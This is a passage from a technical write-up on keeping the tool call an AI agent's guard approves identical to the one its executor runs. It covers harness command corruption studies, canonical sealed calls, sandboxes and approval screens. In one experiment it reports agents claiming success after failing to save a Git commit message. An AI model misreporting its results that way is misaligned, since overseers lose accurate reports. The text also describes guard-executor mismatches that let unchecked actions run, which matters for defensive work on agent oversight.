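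Recorded calls contain the values the shop uses, and generated calls cover values it has not used yet. For the refund, useful boundary cases include whole numbers on both sides of 2⁵³, amounts just below and exactly at the limit, an omitted currency and a `null` currency. A generator that follows the grammar strictly will never produce malformed text that a tolerant parser might accept. This is why Brubaker and colleagues missed a fault in the GnuTLS library that only malformed certificates trigger. In *Grammar Mutation for Testing Input Parsers (Registered Report)*, Bendrissou, Cadar and Donaldson (2023) altered the grammar itself to generate slightly invalid inputs, and found a few inconsistencies in tests on two JSON libraries.

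Each program has to run its real parsing code, since a simplified copy of the executor's parser might parse the call differently. For the refund, the team can leave the tool server unchanged up to the function that contacts the payment service, and replace that function with one that records its arguments. If the policy depends on what the payment service decodes, the test has to include that service too, perhaps through a test account.

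The comparison can itself hide a difference. For example, if the guard and the executor write their decoded account numbers to a JSON log as numbers, a JavaScript program that compares them will read 9314067825501847 and 9314067825501848 as the same floating-point number and report a match. Both components should therefore record each number as a string of digits with a label for its type.

Comparing values too strictly flags differences that don't affect the result. A guard that uses exact decimals stores 42.10 exactly, while a floating-point executor stores a number very slightly above it, but the payment is the same once the executor rounds it to cents. The team has to decide which differences the policy allows and compare amounts on that basis.

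Here are some possible results for a guard in Python and an executor in JavaScript that enforces types and fills in defaults:

| Test call | Guard | Executor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit account number | The same number | The same number | Agreement |
| Amount written as `4.25e1` | 42.5 | 42.5 | Agreement |
| Account number 9007199254740993 | 9007199254740993 | 9007199254740992 | Disagreement |
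| Currency omitted | No currency | `"USD"` | Disagreement |
| Amount written as `"42.50"` | A string | Rejects the call | Rejection by one side |

A call that only the executor rejects doesn't threaten the policy. If only the guard's parser rejects a call, the team should check that the guard refuses it. A guard that logged the parsing error and let the call continue would allow an action it had never checked.

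### Observing a shell command without running it

Yang and colleagues carried out a procedure of this kind for shell commands in a study dated October 2026. They call the property they tested intent-execution correspondence. The intended action, a, is what the model's call means according to the tool's description. For a command, this includes the program, its arguments in order, operators such as pipes, the working directory, the relevant environment variables and the standard input. For a structured tool, it is the set of decoded argument values. If rᵢ is the action that the receiving program decodes at hop i, the definitions are:

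```text
Correspondence:     rᵢ = a for every hop i
First divergence:   the smallest i for which rᵢ ≠ a
```

If the guard is one of the hops, correspondence for a call implies that the guard and the executor agree on it, but they can also agree when correspondence fails. For example, an agent program written in JavaScript might round the refund's account number before sending the call to the guard. The guard and the executor then both receive the rounded number, so the policy holds, but the customer won't get the money. A test should report both whether the guard and the executor agree, which the guard's guarantee depends on, and whether the model's request reached the executor unchanged.

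The researchers kept each agent's normal way of starting the shell and replaced only what would have run, because many of the recorded commands changed or deleted files and were not safe to run again. Bash can read a start-up file before it executes a command, so they supplied one that reported the command text and exited before the command ran. This captured the text after it had passed through the agent's real wrapper. To see what a program would have received from the shell, they substituted a small program that recorded its argument vector. For one way of starting PowerShell, they calculated the received text from PowerShell's rules instead of capturing it, so those results also depend on the calculation being right.

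They then used the receiving shell's own parser to decide whether the action had changed. In a sample of 115 pairs labelled by two people, this method matched the human labels on every pair. A plain string comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of 35 pairs where the two texts had the same effect.

The researchers also checked their method by deliberately introducing faults. They started with a path that delivered 24 sample arguments unchanged, then added seven faults, one at a time. Of the 168 combinations of fault and argument, 30 changed what the target program received, and the method identified the correct hop in all 30. It reported no change in the other 138. Any team can run a similar check by deliberately rounding an account number at one hop and confirming that its test detects the change.

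### Calls that changed in production

The main sample contains 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows in 261 sessions over 11 weeks. The sessions were part of six developers' ordinary work and were not set up for the study.

Most of the percentages in the study refer to "exposed" calls, which the researchers selected by their text before looking at what happened to them:

- A Bash call was exposed if it contained a pair of backslashes, at least 1,000 characters, or a heredoc (a block of text written directly into a command).
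- A PowerShell call was exposed if it started a separate program with at least one fixed argument that was empty or contained a space, a double quotation mark or a backslash.

This selected an exposed group of 11,982 calls, about a quarter of the total, and 1,199 of them (10.0%) changed on the way. For Claude Code's Bash tool, 902 of the 7,491 exposed calls changed (12.0%). No Bash calls outside the exposed group changed, so the rate over all 32,259 Bash calls was about 2.8%. That overall rate is the relevant one for estimating how often an agent's commands go wrong, but the rate for an agent that mainly writes code through the shell is closer to 12.0%.

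The changes came from the Git Bash compatibility layer described earlier, which merges some pairs of backslashes and cuts off very long arguments. It changed 67.0% of exposed calls with a pair of backslashes and every call of at least 8,000 characters. The researchers' own repair was already in use during the last three weeks and rerouted 227 of the 902 calls before they ran in their changed form. Of the 663 calls that ran with merged backslashes, 535 (80.7%) returned no error. The 11 calls that ran after being cut off all failed with an error.

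A silent change of this kind can be hard to spot. Suppose the agent writes a settings file containing `"folder": "C:\\new"`, where JSON uses two backslashes to represent one. If the compatibility layer merges them, the file contains `"C:\new"`, and a JSON parser reads `\n` as a line break. The command succeeds and the file is valid JSON, but the folder's name is wrong. The study counts an action as changed if the shell parses it differently, so the count also includes harmless changes, such as a search with an altered pattern that still finds the same lines.

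PowerShell calls changed less often, in 297 of 4,491 exposed cases (6.6%). PowerShell received the script correctly, but version 5.1 then altered some arguments as it passed them to other programs. In 196 of these calls, a value lost a double quotation mark, and in 127 the program received the wrong number of arguments.

These rates may not apply to other developers. Two people outside the company contributed separate Windows sessions, in which 7 of 657 exposed calls changed, or about 1%. The changes were of the same kinds as in the main sample but much less frequent.

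### Differences between platforms and harnesses

Yang and colleagues call the program that runs an agent its harness. They tested ten harnesses with recorded calls, commands from public benchmarks, or a set of 20 arguments containing difficult characters. The table gives the number of inputs that changed.

| Harness | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 902 of 7,491 (Bash), 125 of 2,407 (PowerShell) | None |
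| Codex | 172 of 2,084 | None |
| Qwen Code | 30 of 31 | None |
| OpenCode | 12 of 99 | None |
| DeepSeek Harness | 2 of 20 | None |
| Gemini CLI | 2 of 20 | None |
| Aider | 4 of 20 | 72 |
| OpenHands | Not tested | 34 |
| SWE-ReX | Not tested | 13 |
| Terminus-2 | Not tested | 186 of 245 |

The rows can't be used to rank the harnesses, because the inputs differ. Qwen Code's 31 inputs were all multi-line commands, which `cmd.exe` cuts off at the first line break. Terminus-2's 245 keystroke batches all contained a tab or an exclamation mark that Bash can interpret. Every harness changed something, but six of the ten changed nothing on Linux.

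On Linux, the changes came from harnesses that processed a command before Bash parsed it. Terminus-2 types commands into an interactive session, where a tab can trigger completion and an exclamation mark can recall an earlier command. OpenHands escaped special characters, and SWE-ReX split commands and rejoined them with semicolons. Aider prompts the model for Bash but passes the result to the system's default shell, which may be dash. In the tests, dash silently changed 45 commands and changed another 27 with an error.

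### Paths that delivered every call

Six harnesses pass a Linux command to Bash as a single argument, and the researchers found no calls that changed on that path. The result covers 1,779 calls from four harnesses, 4,012 calls that nine developers made with Codex and Claude Code, and 161,214 Codex calls from the two outside developers. The difficult arguments also arrived unchanged in 80 runs with four harnesses.

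This result is expected because Linux keeps arguments separate, so no program has to split the command or remove quotation marks before Bash receives it. Bash can still expand a variable or split a file name, but that is part of what the command means. This explanation agrees with the measurements, which makes the result more convincing than the count alone.

Windows was worse only for some calls. The nearly 25,000 Bash calls outside the exposed group all arrived as written, including ordinary commands for listing files, running tests and searching text. Harnesses that passed a whole script as one argument delivered it to PowerShell intact, and problems arose only when PowerShell started another program. An agent that uses PowerShell's built-in commands would avoid that source of changes.

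Of 22 MCP servers tested, 12 changed none of the difficult arguments. All three servers that passed a commit message to Git delivered it correctly on both Windows and Linux. Four servers that passed a command to a shell as one string changed nothing on Linux, but some of them changed arguments on Windows.

Structured JSON arguments avoided the shell but did not guarantee a correct result. Three of the four structured servers stored every value on each platform as specified in their descriptions. The exceptions came from how the tools themselves handled a value. A server that fetches web pages changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash, and a database server described a table that didn't exist when the table's name needed quotation marks.

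How instructions reach an agent can matter as much as its tools. Yang and colleagues passed the instructions for 46 benchmark tasks to Qwen Code on Windows. When they passed the instructions as a command-line argument, 33 were cut at the first line break, three lost all their double quotation marks and five were too long for `cmd.exe`. All 46 arrived correctly from a file. The researchers then ran ten tasks, on which the agent scored zero with the argument and passed 6 of 30 runs with the file, close to its 7 of 30 on Linux.

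### Why transcripts blamed the model

When a changed command fails, the shell reports an error in the text it received. The transcript shows that error after the model's original command, so readers will tend to assume the model made a mistake.

The production sessions contained 426 errors in which Bash or Python could not parse a command. To find the cause of each, Yang and colleagues had the receiving program parse the model's original text without running it. If that failed, the model had made the mistake. If it succeeded, they sent the text through the harness again and checked whether it changed. They attributed 306 of the errors to the path between the model and the program, and 84 to the model. In the remaining 36, the receiving program got valid text, but a program it started reported the error.

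The earlier figure of 95.1% comes from a test in which language-model judges read transcripts of 102 failures that two people had also labelled. A judge that read each transcript in one pass attributed 97 failures to the model and identified none of the 56 that the path had caused. A judge that went through each transcript step by step found 29 of the 56 but also wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 to the path. The hop-by-hop method found 54 of the 56 and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path.

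The researchers deliberately sampled from each type of verdict, so the 56 path failures can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. The sample also leaves out silent changes, which produce no error for a judge to explain.

The agents also wrongly concluded that their own commands were at fault. In one experiment, models had to run a test file called `test_app (v2) & more.py` through a PowerShell path that removes quotation marks. All 13 models reached through an API quoted the name correctly on their first attempt. PowerShell then reported an error about the `&`, and the models began rewriting their correct commands. In a similar task, the same models had to save a change in Git with a message containing quotation marks. Only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 the model failed but claimed success.

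In the production sessions, the agents recovered from 162 of the 306 path failures by retrying, which took two to eight steps. They gave up on 30 after retrying and never retried the other 114. Each call that eventually succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens as a single clean request.

### How one fault hides the next

A path can have two faults while a test shows only one. On one PowerShell path, the harness's wrapper removes quotation marks from a command, and PowerShell 5.1 can then damage the arguments it passes to another program. The second fault appears only after someone repairs the wrapper, because until then PowerShell either stops with an error or receives text without the quotation marks that the second fault would have affected.

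Yang and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded actions with one hop repaired at a time. They used pairs of tasks that differed in one piece of text, and examined 69 pairs in which the path had caused the harder task to fail:

| Repair | Failures that then passed |
|---|---|
| The wrapper alone | 31 of 69 |
| The hand-over to the program alone | 0 of 69 |
| Both | 69 of 69 |

38 failures could not be fixed without repairing the hand-over, but a team that made only that repair would conclude that the hand-over was harmless. The procedure therefore repairs the first changed hop, reruns the call and then looks for another change.

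Replays also help confirm the cause. Across three Windows paths, 137 of 173 failures with a changed call passed after the researchers repaired the hops they had identified, compared with none of the 187 failures without a changed call. The actions were the same before and after the repairs, so the difference cannot be due to a luckier second attempt by the model.

Comparing a call with a supposedly correct reference path misses any fault that both paths share. QuoteBench's reference path runs the command from a temporary file, which bypasses the wrapper but still uses PowerShell's normal way of passing arguments. It therefore detected all 20 failures caused by the wrapper on one path and none of the 48 caused by argument passing on another.

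The test also has to reproduce the conditions of a real session. The replay used the shortest wrapper each harness generates. In 231 of the 306 path failures, that wrapper would have delivered the call correctly, and only the longer wrapper from the actual session changed it. The measured rate of changed calls is therefore a lower bound. A team that tests its harness only in new sessions could miss most failures of this kind.

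### What a clean result shows

The 161,214 unchanged Linux calls put a limit on how common changes could be. If each call has an independent probability p of changing, the chance of seeing no change in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

```text
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
  = 3 / 161,214
  ≈ 1 in 54,000
```

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower or zero.

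The calculation assumes that the calls are independent, but they came from only two developers. People repeat commands and work on the same projects for weeks, so their later calls add less information than a new developer's would. A standard correction for grouped samples divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls per developer and ρ is the correlation between calls from the same person. If each developer made half the calls, a correlation of only 0.001 would reduce the sample to the equivalent of about 2,000 independent calls, and the limit would be roughly 1 in 660.

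Easy calls also add little evidence. On Windows, 23% of the Bash calls were exposed, and all the changes were among them. If the same share of the Linux calls had been exposed, about 37,000 would have had a realistic chance of changing. The limit for those calls would be about 1 in 12,000, even if all were independent.

The bound also applies only to calls drawn from the same source. The rate of changes in exposed Windows calls differed about ninefold between the company's developers and the two outside developers, so results from one group don't reliably predict results from another.

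A low rate of disagreement in ordinary traffic does not predict the rate for inputs that someone has chosen because two parsers read them differently. Brubaker and colleagues found a GnuTLS fault that none of their 243,246 real certificates triggered, and that sample was larger than the Linux calls. By the rule of three, certificates that trigger the fault should make up less than about 1 in 81,000 of those in use, but GnuTLS would mishandle every one it received.

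A test that finds no mismatches cannot show that the parsers agree on every string a model might write. Generated boundary cases help because they concentrate on inputs where parsers are known to differ, but they cover only the differences that the test's author thought of or the generator happened to reach. They also cannot be used to estimate how often parsers disagree in real traffic, because they are not a random sample of it. A team should report results for recorded calls and boundary cases separately, with the number of recorded calls and a list of the boundary cases.

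Testing can amount to a proof when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. If the shop's guard rewrites every amount with two decimal places and allows only refunds below 500, there are 49,999 possible amounts, from 0.01 to 499.99. A script can send each one through the executor's parser in a few minutes. If they all come back unchanged, and the parser treats the amount the same way whatever the other fields contain, the round-trip premise holds for amounts with that version of the executor. The shop could also test every currency it accepts, but there are too many sixteen-digit account numbers to try. For those, it would need an argument about how the parser handles whole numbers, or a different way of sending the account numbers.

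## Designs that make the checked call the one executed

Testing can reveal differences in how a guard and an executor parse a call, but it can rarely rule them all out. Developers can avoid much of this testing by passing the executor the values the guard approved, or a new copy of them written in a predictable way, so that the executor never parses the model's text. This is harder to do for shell commands, which may also need a check by the operating system or the database.

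### Why checking and then forwarding fails

Gateways commonly parse a call, check it and forward the original bytes. In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared this arrangement with several others on 7,412 inputs that combined unusual names, values and numbers. They used a Python guard and a Python executor that treated repeated names differently. With no special precautions, the executor ran an action other than the approved one on 361 inputs. Strict schema validation lowered this to 352. A guard that parsed and checked the call once, then forwarded the original bytes, left it at 361.

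Validation fails here because it checks only the values that the guard decoded. A verified parser in the guard and constrained decoding at the model provider have the same limitation, because neither affects how the executor reads the bytes.

Some guards parse the call with two different parsers and refuse it if the results differ. Call the parsers P₁ and P₂:

```text
The guard checks:        P₁(b) = P₂(b)
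The guarantee requires:  P₁(b) = E(b)
```

The second line follows from the first only if P₂ reads every allowed input as the executor does. Suppose the guard compares Python's parser with a Go decoder that stores account numbers as 64-bit integers. Both read 9314067825501847 exactly, so the guard allows the refund, and the JavaScript executor then rounds the number. If JavaScript's parser had been one of the two, the guard would have detected the difference. Similarly, a comparison of two Python configurations in the study missed disagreements with a particular Go decoder, but caught them once that decoder was one of the pair.

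The guard therefore needs a copy of the executor's parser, with the same version, options and schema, and the team has to update both together. This is impractical if another company runs the executor. Comparison also can't fix the problems it detects. The guard rejects every attempt to refund the customer with account 9314067825501847, so the money doesn't go to the wrong account, but the customer never receives it.

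### One parse in one process

If the guard and the tool run in the same program, that program can parse the call once and give both of them the result. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz call this a shared parse. Their version has four steps:

1. Parse the original bytes, and also any string argument that the operator has marked in the approved schema as containing JSON.
2. Keep only the fields that the approved schema declares, at every level, and fill in its defaults.
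3. Have the guard check the resulting object.
4. If the guard allows the call, run the tool on that same object.

The second step fills in a missing currency before the guard checks the call, so the tool has no default currency left to add. It also removes a new field such as `goodwill_credit` until someone adds it to the approved schema. If the tool now requires a new field that this step removes, it rejects the call, as the executors did in the researchers' tests, and the shop can see that something is out of date.

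Dropping unknown fields is safe for the policy, but it hides misspelled names such as `curency`. Rejecting them with an error is more helpful to the model.

With the shared parse, none of the 7,412 inputs led an executor to run a different action from the one checked. The executors included Python's parser, two Go decoders and both official MCP kits, and the result was the same when the inputs were nested inside other objects or placed in JSON strings. Without the step that drops undeclared fields, 48 inputs led to a different action with one Go library, and without the step that parses JSON strings, up to 148 did. The shared parse blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls, 200 of which needed a default.

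Those totals make the test look larger than it was. In the Python pair described above, only 361 of the 7,412 inputs caused a wrong action without protection, so the rest could not show whether the shared parse helped. The researchers also built the inputs from kinds of disagreement they already knew about. The better reason to trust the design is that it leaves no second parse of the original bytes. The ordinary calls were written by six commercial models for just four tools, so they provide little evidence about how often the design would obstruct more complicated calls.

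The implementation has gaps as well. It does not check types or interpret `oneOf` and `anyOf`, the keywords that let an argument take alternative forms. Only 2.0% of the tools in the researchers' survey used these or related keywords, but 23.6% of the servers had at least one such tool. The implementation also parses JSON inside a string only if the schema marks that string, and none of the surveyed schemas did. Someone would have to add the marks after reading each tool's description.

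A shared parse cannot correct a value that the parser gets wrong. In a JavaScript program, the guard and the tool would both receive the rounded account number, so the policy would hold but the refund would not reach the customer.

The remaining assumption is that the object stays the same between the check and the tool. But a framework may convert values to match the tool's parameter types, and a plug-in may edit the arguments. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined ten agent frameworks and related software, and found that arguments could change after approval in four of the eight it could measure. Developers can reduce this risk by doing all conversions before the guard runs and making the object read-only afterwards. The check is also still part of the agent's own software, which is the drawback AWS names.

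### A canonical copy between processes

When the guard and the executor are separate programs, the guard has to send the approved call as bytes for the executor to parse. The guard can make that parse predictable by sending its own copy of the call in canonical form. This relies on the round-trip condition, but the executor only has to recover the guard's values from one spelling of each call.

For JSON, the usual choice is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman published as RFC 8785 in 2020. JCS removes optional white space, sorts the property names in each object, and uses escape codes only where JSON requires them. It writes numbers as JavaScript does, so `42.50`, `42.5` and `4.25e1` all become `42.5`.

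JCS also has JavaScript's limit on whole numbers because it treats every number as 64-bit floating point. A serializer that follows it exactly writes account number 9314067825501847 as 9314067825501848. If the guard checks the exact number and then serializes it, the guard itself changes the call after checking it. A serializer that keeps all the digits departs from JCS, and a JavaScript executor would still round the number on arrival. The round trip fails in both cases, so the earlier remedies, strings for long account numbers and a limit on whole numbers, are still necessary.

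Ordinary JSON output is not a reliable substitute for JCS. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit ties an approval to a hash of the call, a short value computed from its bytes, but it writes floating-point numbers in Python's style. Python writes a floating-point 42 as `42.0`, for example, while JavaScript writes it as `42`. Kodathala and colleagues report that three of five sample numbers would hash differently in a verifier written in another language. The verifier refuses a call when the hashes differ, so a valid refund may fail, but no unapproved refund goes through.

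A canonical form must also distinguish between different actions. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that authorizes agents' actions by their canonical form. In one example, an email body of `ok` followed by a space has the same canonical bytes as plain `ok`. The space hardly matters in an email, but it could be part of a file name or a search pattern. If the executor then runs the original version, it runs a different call from the one approved. Running the trimmed version would match the approval but change the model's request.

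#### Authenticating the call

Canonical bytes do not prove that the guard approved them, so in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's design the guard adds a seal computed from the call, its identifier and a key that only the guard and the executor have. If another program changes a single byte, the seal no longer matches. The executor checks the seal before it parses anything, and runs the call only under that identifier. It then seals the result with the same identifier, so the result of one refund cannot be attached to another that is in progress at the same time.

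Anyone who holds the key can create a valid seal, and an exact copy of an earlier message still passes. The executor therefore has to remember which messages it has accepted, at least until they expire. It also has to refuse every call without a valid seal, or a program could bypass the guard to reach the tool. Faramesh likewise runs a call only if it comes with a signed approval that matches the call's hash.

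Including the call's identifier in the hash also keeps two identical refunds apart. Faramesh prevents double execution by running each hash only once, and a test with a million copies of one request produced no duplicate executions. As Fatmi describes it, this would also merge two real refunds of the same amount to the same account, which a shop might owe after losing two identical parcels. With the identifier included, the shop can pay both, and a retry won't pay either one again as long as it reuses the original identifier.

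The extra processing takes little time. Fatmi reports a median of 2.24 milliseconds for a decision on one workstation, and Kodathala and colleagues report 3.5 milliseconds for a call that needs approval. Both are the developers' own measurements and leave out network delays. A team also has to modify both programs and manage the key, which is a larger burden than the delay. If an outside company runs the executor and won't check a seal, the guard can still send a canonical copy over an encrypted connection, but the shop then has to trust every proxy that decrypts it.

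#### Running a stored copy

The guard can also keep the approved call and run it itself. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU that converts each call into a canonical description and stores it. If the call needs a person's approval, the gateway gives the agent an identifier. After the approval, the agent sends the identifier back and the gateway runs its stored copy. If the agent also sends arguments whose hash differs from the stored hash, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing.

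The researchers used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, to prove that the user approved every executed action and that each approval works only once. The first result depends on three stated assumptions, one of which is that users decide from the gateway's own display, not from the agent's explanation of the call. The Tamarin model treats an action as an abstract value, so the proof does not cover how a payment service parses the gateway's request, which needs separate evidence.

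### Commands: intact delivery, argument vectors and typed tools

A canonical copy of a shell command ensures only that the shell receives the text the guard checked. The shell then parses that text again. A team can accept the second parse and focus on delivering the text accurately, or it can run the command without a shell.

#### Delivering the text unchanged

Yang and colleagues developed INTACT to deliver commands accurately. They first test each hop on a given path to find which ones alter commands. INTACT then sends the text by a route that those hops do not parse, such as a file the shell reads, an argument vector, standard input or an encoded argument. Adding quotation marks is less reliable because the next program may parse those too. In the team's fault-injection test, quoting every argument again repaired only 3 of the 30 changed calls.

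When no route can carry the text, INTACT refuses the call and tells the agent what did not run and why. For example, it refuses a multi-line command for `cmd.exe`.

INTACT made the repairs in the replays described earlier, after which 137 of the 173 failures with a changed call (79.2%) passed. The other 36 failed for these reasons:

| Reason | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The task failed at a step that the path had not changed | 22 |
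| The agent had given up after a misleading error in the original run | 12 |
| The command used a construct that INTACT's method does not cover | 2 |

Only the last two failures reflect a limit of the delivery method. The others still help estimate the benefit, because accurate delivery does not correct a model's mistakes.

Within Claude Code, INTACT added a median of 4 milliseconds per call across the 3,577 calls it rerouted during the developers' ordinary work. A version for other harnesses, which wraps PowerShell, added 396 milliseconds. As an alternative to INTACT, the tool's response can show the model both the text the agent sent and the text the shell received, but this did not significantly improve the results of the two models tested.

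A guard has to check the original command, because the rerouted version may only tell the shell to read a file. That file must also stay the same between the check and the run. Even then, the guard has to predict how the shell will expand variables, patterns and embedded commands.

#### Leaving out the shell

If the agent only needs to run one known program, it can supply an argument vector directly. In Python, deleting the shop's draft looks like this:

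```python
subprocess.run(["rm", "--", "draft 2.txt"])
```

On Linux, Python passes this list to `rm` without starting a shell. The guard can check the same list. A space, dollar sign or asterisk is an ordinary character in the file name. The agent can't use pipes, variables or file-name patterns, so another tool would have to list the files first.

The program still parses its own arguments, which is why the example includes `--` before the file name. On Windows, Python has to join the list into a single command line, so the result again depends on how the receiving program splits it. An argument vector also gives little protection if it starts another interpreter, as in `["bash", "-c", "rm draft 2.txt"]`, where the last item is a complete shell command. ASU, which stores commands as argument vectors, warns the person approving the call when it finds such code.

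#### Replacing commands with narrow tools

A `delete_draft` tool could take only a file name. Its code would look for the file in one fixed folder and call the operating system's delete function directly, without a shell or option parser. The guard would only have to check that the name begins with `draft`.

A narrower tool can also remove an argument that causes trouble. The refund tool could take an order number instead of an account number, and the refund service would find the account in the payment record. The sixteen-digit account number would then never pass through the model, the agent program or the guard. The guard would check that the order belongs to the customer, and the policy would rely on the service to look up the right account.

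Strict types help with amounts too. The Agent Payments Protocol, published by Google for purchases by agents, stores an amount as a single whole number. ASU rejects undeclared arguments and allows at most one amount and one currency in a call, so the guard and the executor cannot read different fields as the amount.

The effect on the agent's success is less certain. In Yang and colleagues' tests on 135 multi-step tasks, three Qwen models answered 6 to 26 fewer correctly through an accurate shell path than with direct JSON arguments, while a fourth model did no worse. In the small QuoteBench pilot, however, models did better with ordinary commands than with structured operations. Narrow tools also take time to write and maintain, and an agent that develops software will need commands that nobody has turned into a tool.

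### Checks at the point of effect

However a shell interprets a command, to delete a file it has to send the operating system a request to delete a particular path. A sandbox, which restricts what a program can do, can check that request without interpreting the command. If the sandbox allows deletions only in the drafts folder, `rm draft 2.txt` cannot delete an invoice stored elsewhere, even if the guard misread the command.

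NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that this control belongs in the operating system because an agent program can check a call's arguments but not what happens after the call starts another program. Operating-system limits apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. NVIDIA recommends restricting network connections to approved destinations and blocking writes to the agent's configuration files and to anything outside its working folder.

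A fixed sandbox has to apply the same limits to every task because it has no information about a call's purpose. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) instead places a small check around each operation inside a tool, such as writing a file or opening a connection. The client sends rules for the current call, and the check applies them once the actual path or address is known. A separate analysis of the tool's code confirms that no operation bypasses its check.

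Adam and colleagues tested this on three scenarios, each in an acceptable and an unacceptable version. Their prototype made the right decision in all six cases, compared with three for a fixed sandbox around the whole tool server. The fixed sandbox blocked a settings-file change that the user had requested, for example. Six cases are too few to estimate how often either design would fail. Adam and colleagues also assumed that a suitable policy was available for every call, and tool developers would have to rewrite their code to include the checks.

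#### What a permission cannot express

Sandboxes and database permissions control access to files, network addresses and tables, but a shop's policy is about customers and orders. A database permission may let the refund service add rows to the refunds table, but it allows a row for account 9314067825501848 as well as one for 9314067825501847. Both numbers can be valid, and the permission contains no record of which one belongs to the customer.

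Sometimes the shop can enforce the missing relationship in the database. If every refund contains an order number and an account number, a constraint can require that pair to match a row in the payments table. The database checks the values it is about to store, so the rule holds regardless of how earlier programs parsed the call. This only works if the payment records are in the same database, and an outside payment service would not enforce the shop's constraint.

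*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a more general check called EffectMatch. Before an operation runs, the application specifies the approved changes, based on the request, the current data and its business rules. EffectMatch runs the operation in a database transaction, a group of changes the database can still undo, and records everything the operation writes. It makes the changes permanent only if they match the approved ones.

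For the refund, the approved change would be one new row containing the account that made the original payment. If the executor rounds the account number, the row contains a different account, and EffectMatch cancels the transaction if it compares the actual values. EffectMatch can also compare only the type of operation, the table and the number of writes. That comparison would pass the wrong refund, because the wrong refund also adds one row to the refunds table.

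Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on twelve business tasks whose correct changes they had worked out in advance. It accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs whose results differed from the approved ones. It also accepted 27 runs in which a repeated call had left the data correct, though a check of the calls alone might have rejected them. In a larger test with 206 tasks, it accepted all 618 correct runs and no incorrect results. The approved changes in that test came from saved successful runs, so the test measured how well EffectMatch compares results, not how easily an application can work out the right result beforehand.

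The transaction has to stay open until the check finishes, and the PostgreSQL version locks the relevant tables in the meantime. The method also depends on recording every change. A transfer through an outside payment service usually can't wait inside the shop's transaction, so EffectMatch controls the request before sending it and compares the result afterwards. If the comparison finds a difference, EffectMatch can stop later steps but cannot take the money back.

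### What an approval screen and an audit log must show

A person who approves refunds is also a guard, and the page that shows them the call can introduce its own parser differential. If the page parses the account number as a JavaScript number, it rounds it to 9314067825501848, even though the automated guard and the executor both have the correct value. The page should receive the number as a string and display the call that will run.

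ASU builds its approval screen from the stored canonical call. The screen puts text values in quotation marks and shows their types, so the string `"true"` looks different from the Boolean `true`. It names every recipient and account, makes invisible characters visible, and lets the user expand long values. The agent's explanation appears in a separate box, labelled as untrusted. Raw JSON would be a poor substitute because, as Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out, people can easily overlook a repeated name or an escaped letter.

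Kodathala and colleagues tested this display on 15 language models acting as approvers, using 23 calls that differed from the user's task and 11 harmless ones. When the models saw only the agent's description, they refused 30% of the calls that differed. With the full display, they refused 98%, but they also refused 16% of the harmless calls. Of those 103 mistaken refusals, 88 mentioned placeholder text that the researchers used in place of real messages, so the rate might be lower in practice. The study had no human participants, and people may read the screen less carefully than a model does.

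People are less likely to read approval requests carefully when they get many of them. NVIDIA warns that developers can get used to approving actions without reviewing them. An organization should probably save approvals for calls with serious consequences and leave the rest to the guard.

An audit log that contains only the guard's values will look correct even when the executor did something else. It should also contain what the executor received and decoded. For one refund, the main entries would be:

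| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Call identifier | `call_81` |
| Policy and schema versions | `refunds-12`, `issue_refund-4` |
| Values the guard checked | Account `"9314067825501847"`, amount `"42.5"`, currency `"USD"` |
| Decision and approver | Allowed by the policy, no person involved |
| Hash of the bytes sent | Computed by the guard |
| Hash of the bytes received | Computed by the executor |
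| Values the executor decoded | Account `"9314067825501847"`, amount `"42.5"`, currency `"USD"` |
| Result | The payment service's transaction number |

As in the tests described earlier, the log stores numbers as strings. Matching hashes show that the bytes arrived unchanged, and matching values show that both programs decoded them the same way.

Faramesh and ASU also link their log records in a hash chain. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so someone who changes an old record would have to recompute the hashes in all the later ones. ASU adds a secret key to the calculation, so only someone with the key can recompute them. The chain protects records from later changes, but it doesn't show whether a value such as an account number was correct when it was logged.

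### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on who controls the executor and how much freedom the agent needs.

| Situation | Suitable design | Main cost | What still has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard and the tool run in one program | Parse once and share the object | The check is part of the agent's software | Nothing changes the object after the check |
| One organization controls a separate guard and executor | Send a canonical copy with a seal | Changes to both programs and a shared key | The executor recovers the guard's values |
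| An outside company runs the executor | Send a canonical copy and test the executor regularly | Weaker evidence, and new tests after updates | The executor recovers the values and no proxy changes them |
| The agent runs one known program | Use an argument vector | No pipes, variables or file-name patterns | The program reads its arguments as the guard does |
| The agent repeats a few business operations | Write narrow typed tools | Development and maintenance | Each tool's code does what its description says |
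| The agent needs a full shell | Deliver the text unchanged and use a sandbox | The sandbox can enforce only general limits | The sandbox covers every effect the policy restricts |
| All the effects are in one database | Compare the changes before making them permanent | Open transactions and locked tables | The approved result is right and the record of changes is complete |

A team can combine these designs. For example, a sandbox limits the damage if a typed tool contains an error, and a database constraint can catch a wrong account number in a canonical call. If a policy depends on what a shell command means and no sandbox rule can express that policy, the guard should refuse the command or the team should provide a narrower tool.

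### The refund as a sealed canonical call

Suppose the shop controls both the guard and the refund service and chooses a sealed canonical copy. It first changes the schema so that an account number is a string of sixteen digits, and forbids undeclared fields. The currency remains optional and defaults to US dollars. The customer paid in dollars, and the model writes these arguments:

```json
{"account_number": "9314067825501847", "amount": 42.50}
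```

The guard parses the text and fills in the default, which gives it three values:

```text
account_number = "9314067825501847"
amount         = 42.5
currency       = "USD"
```

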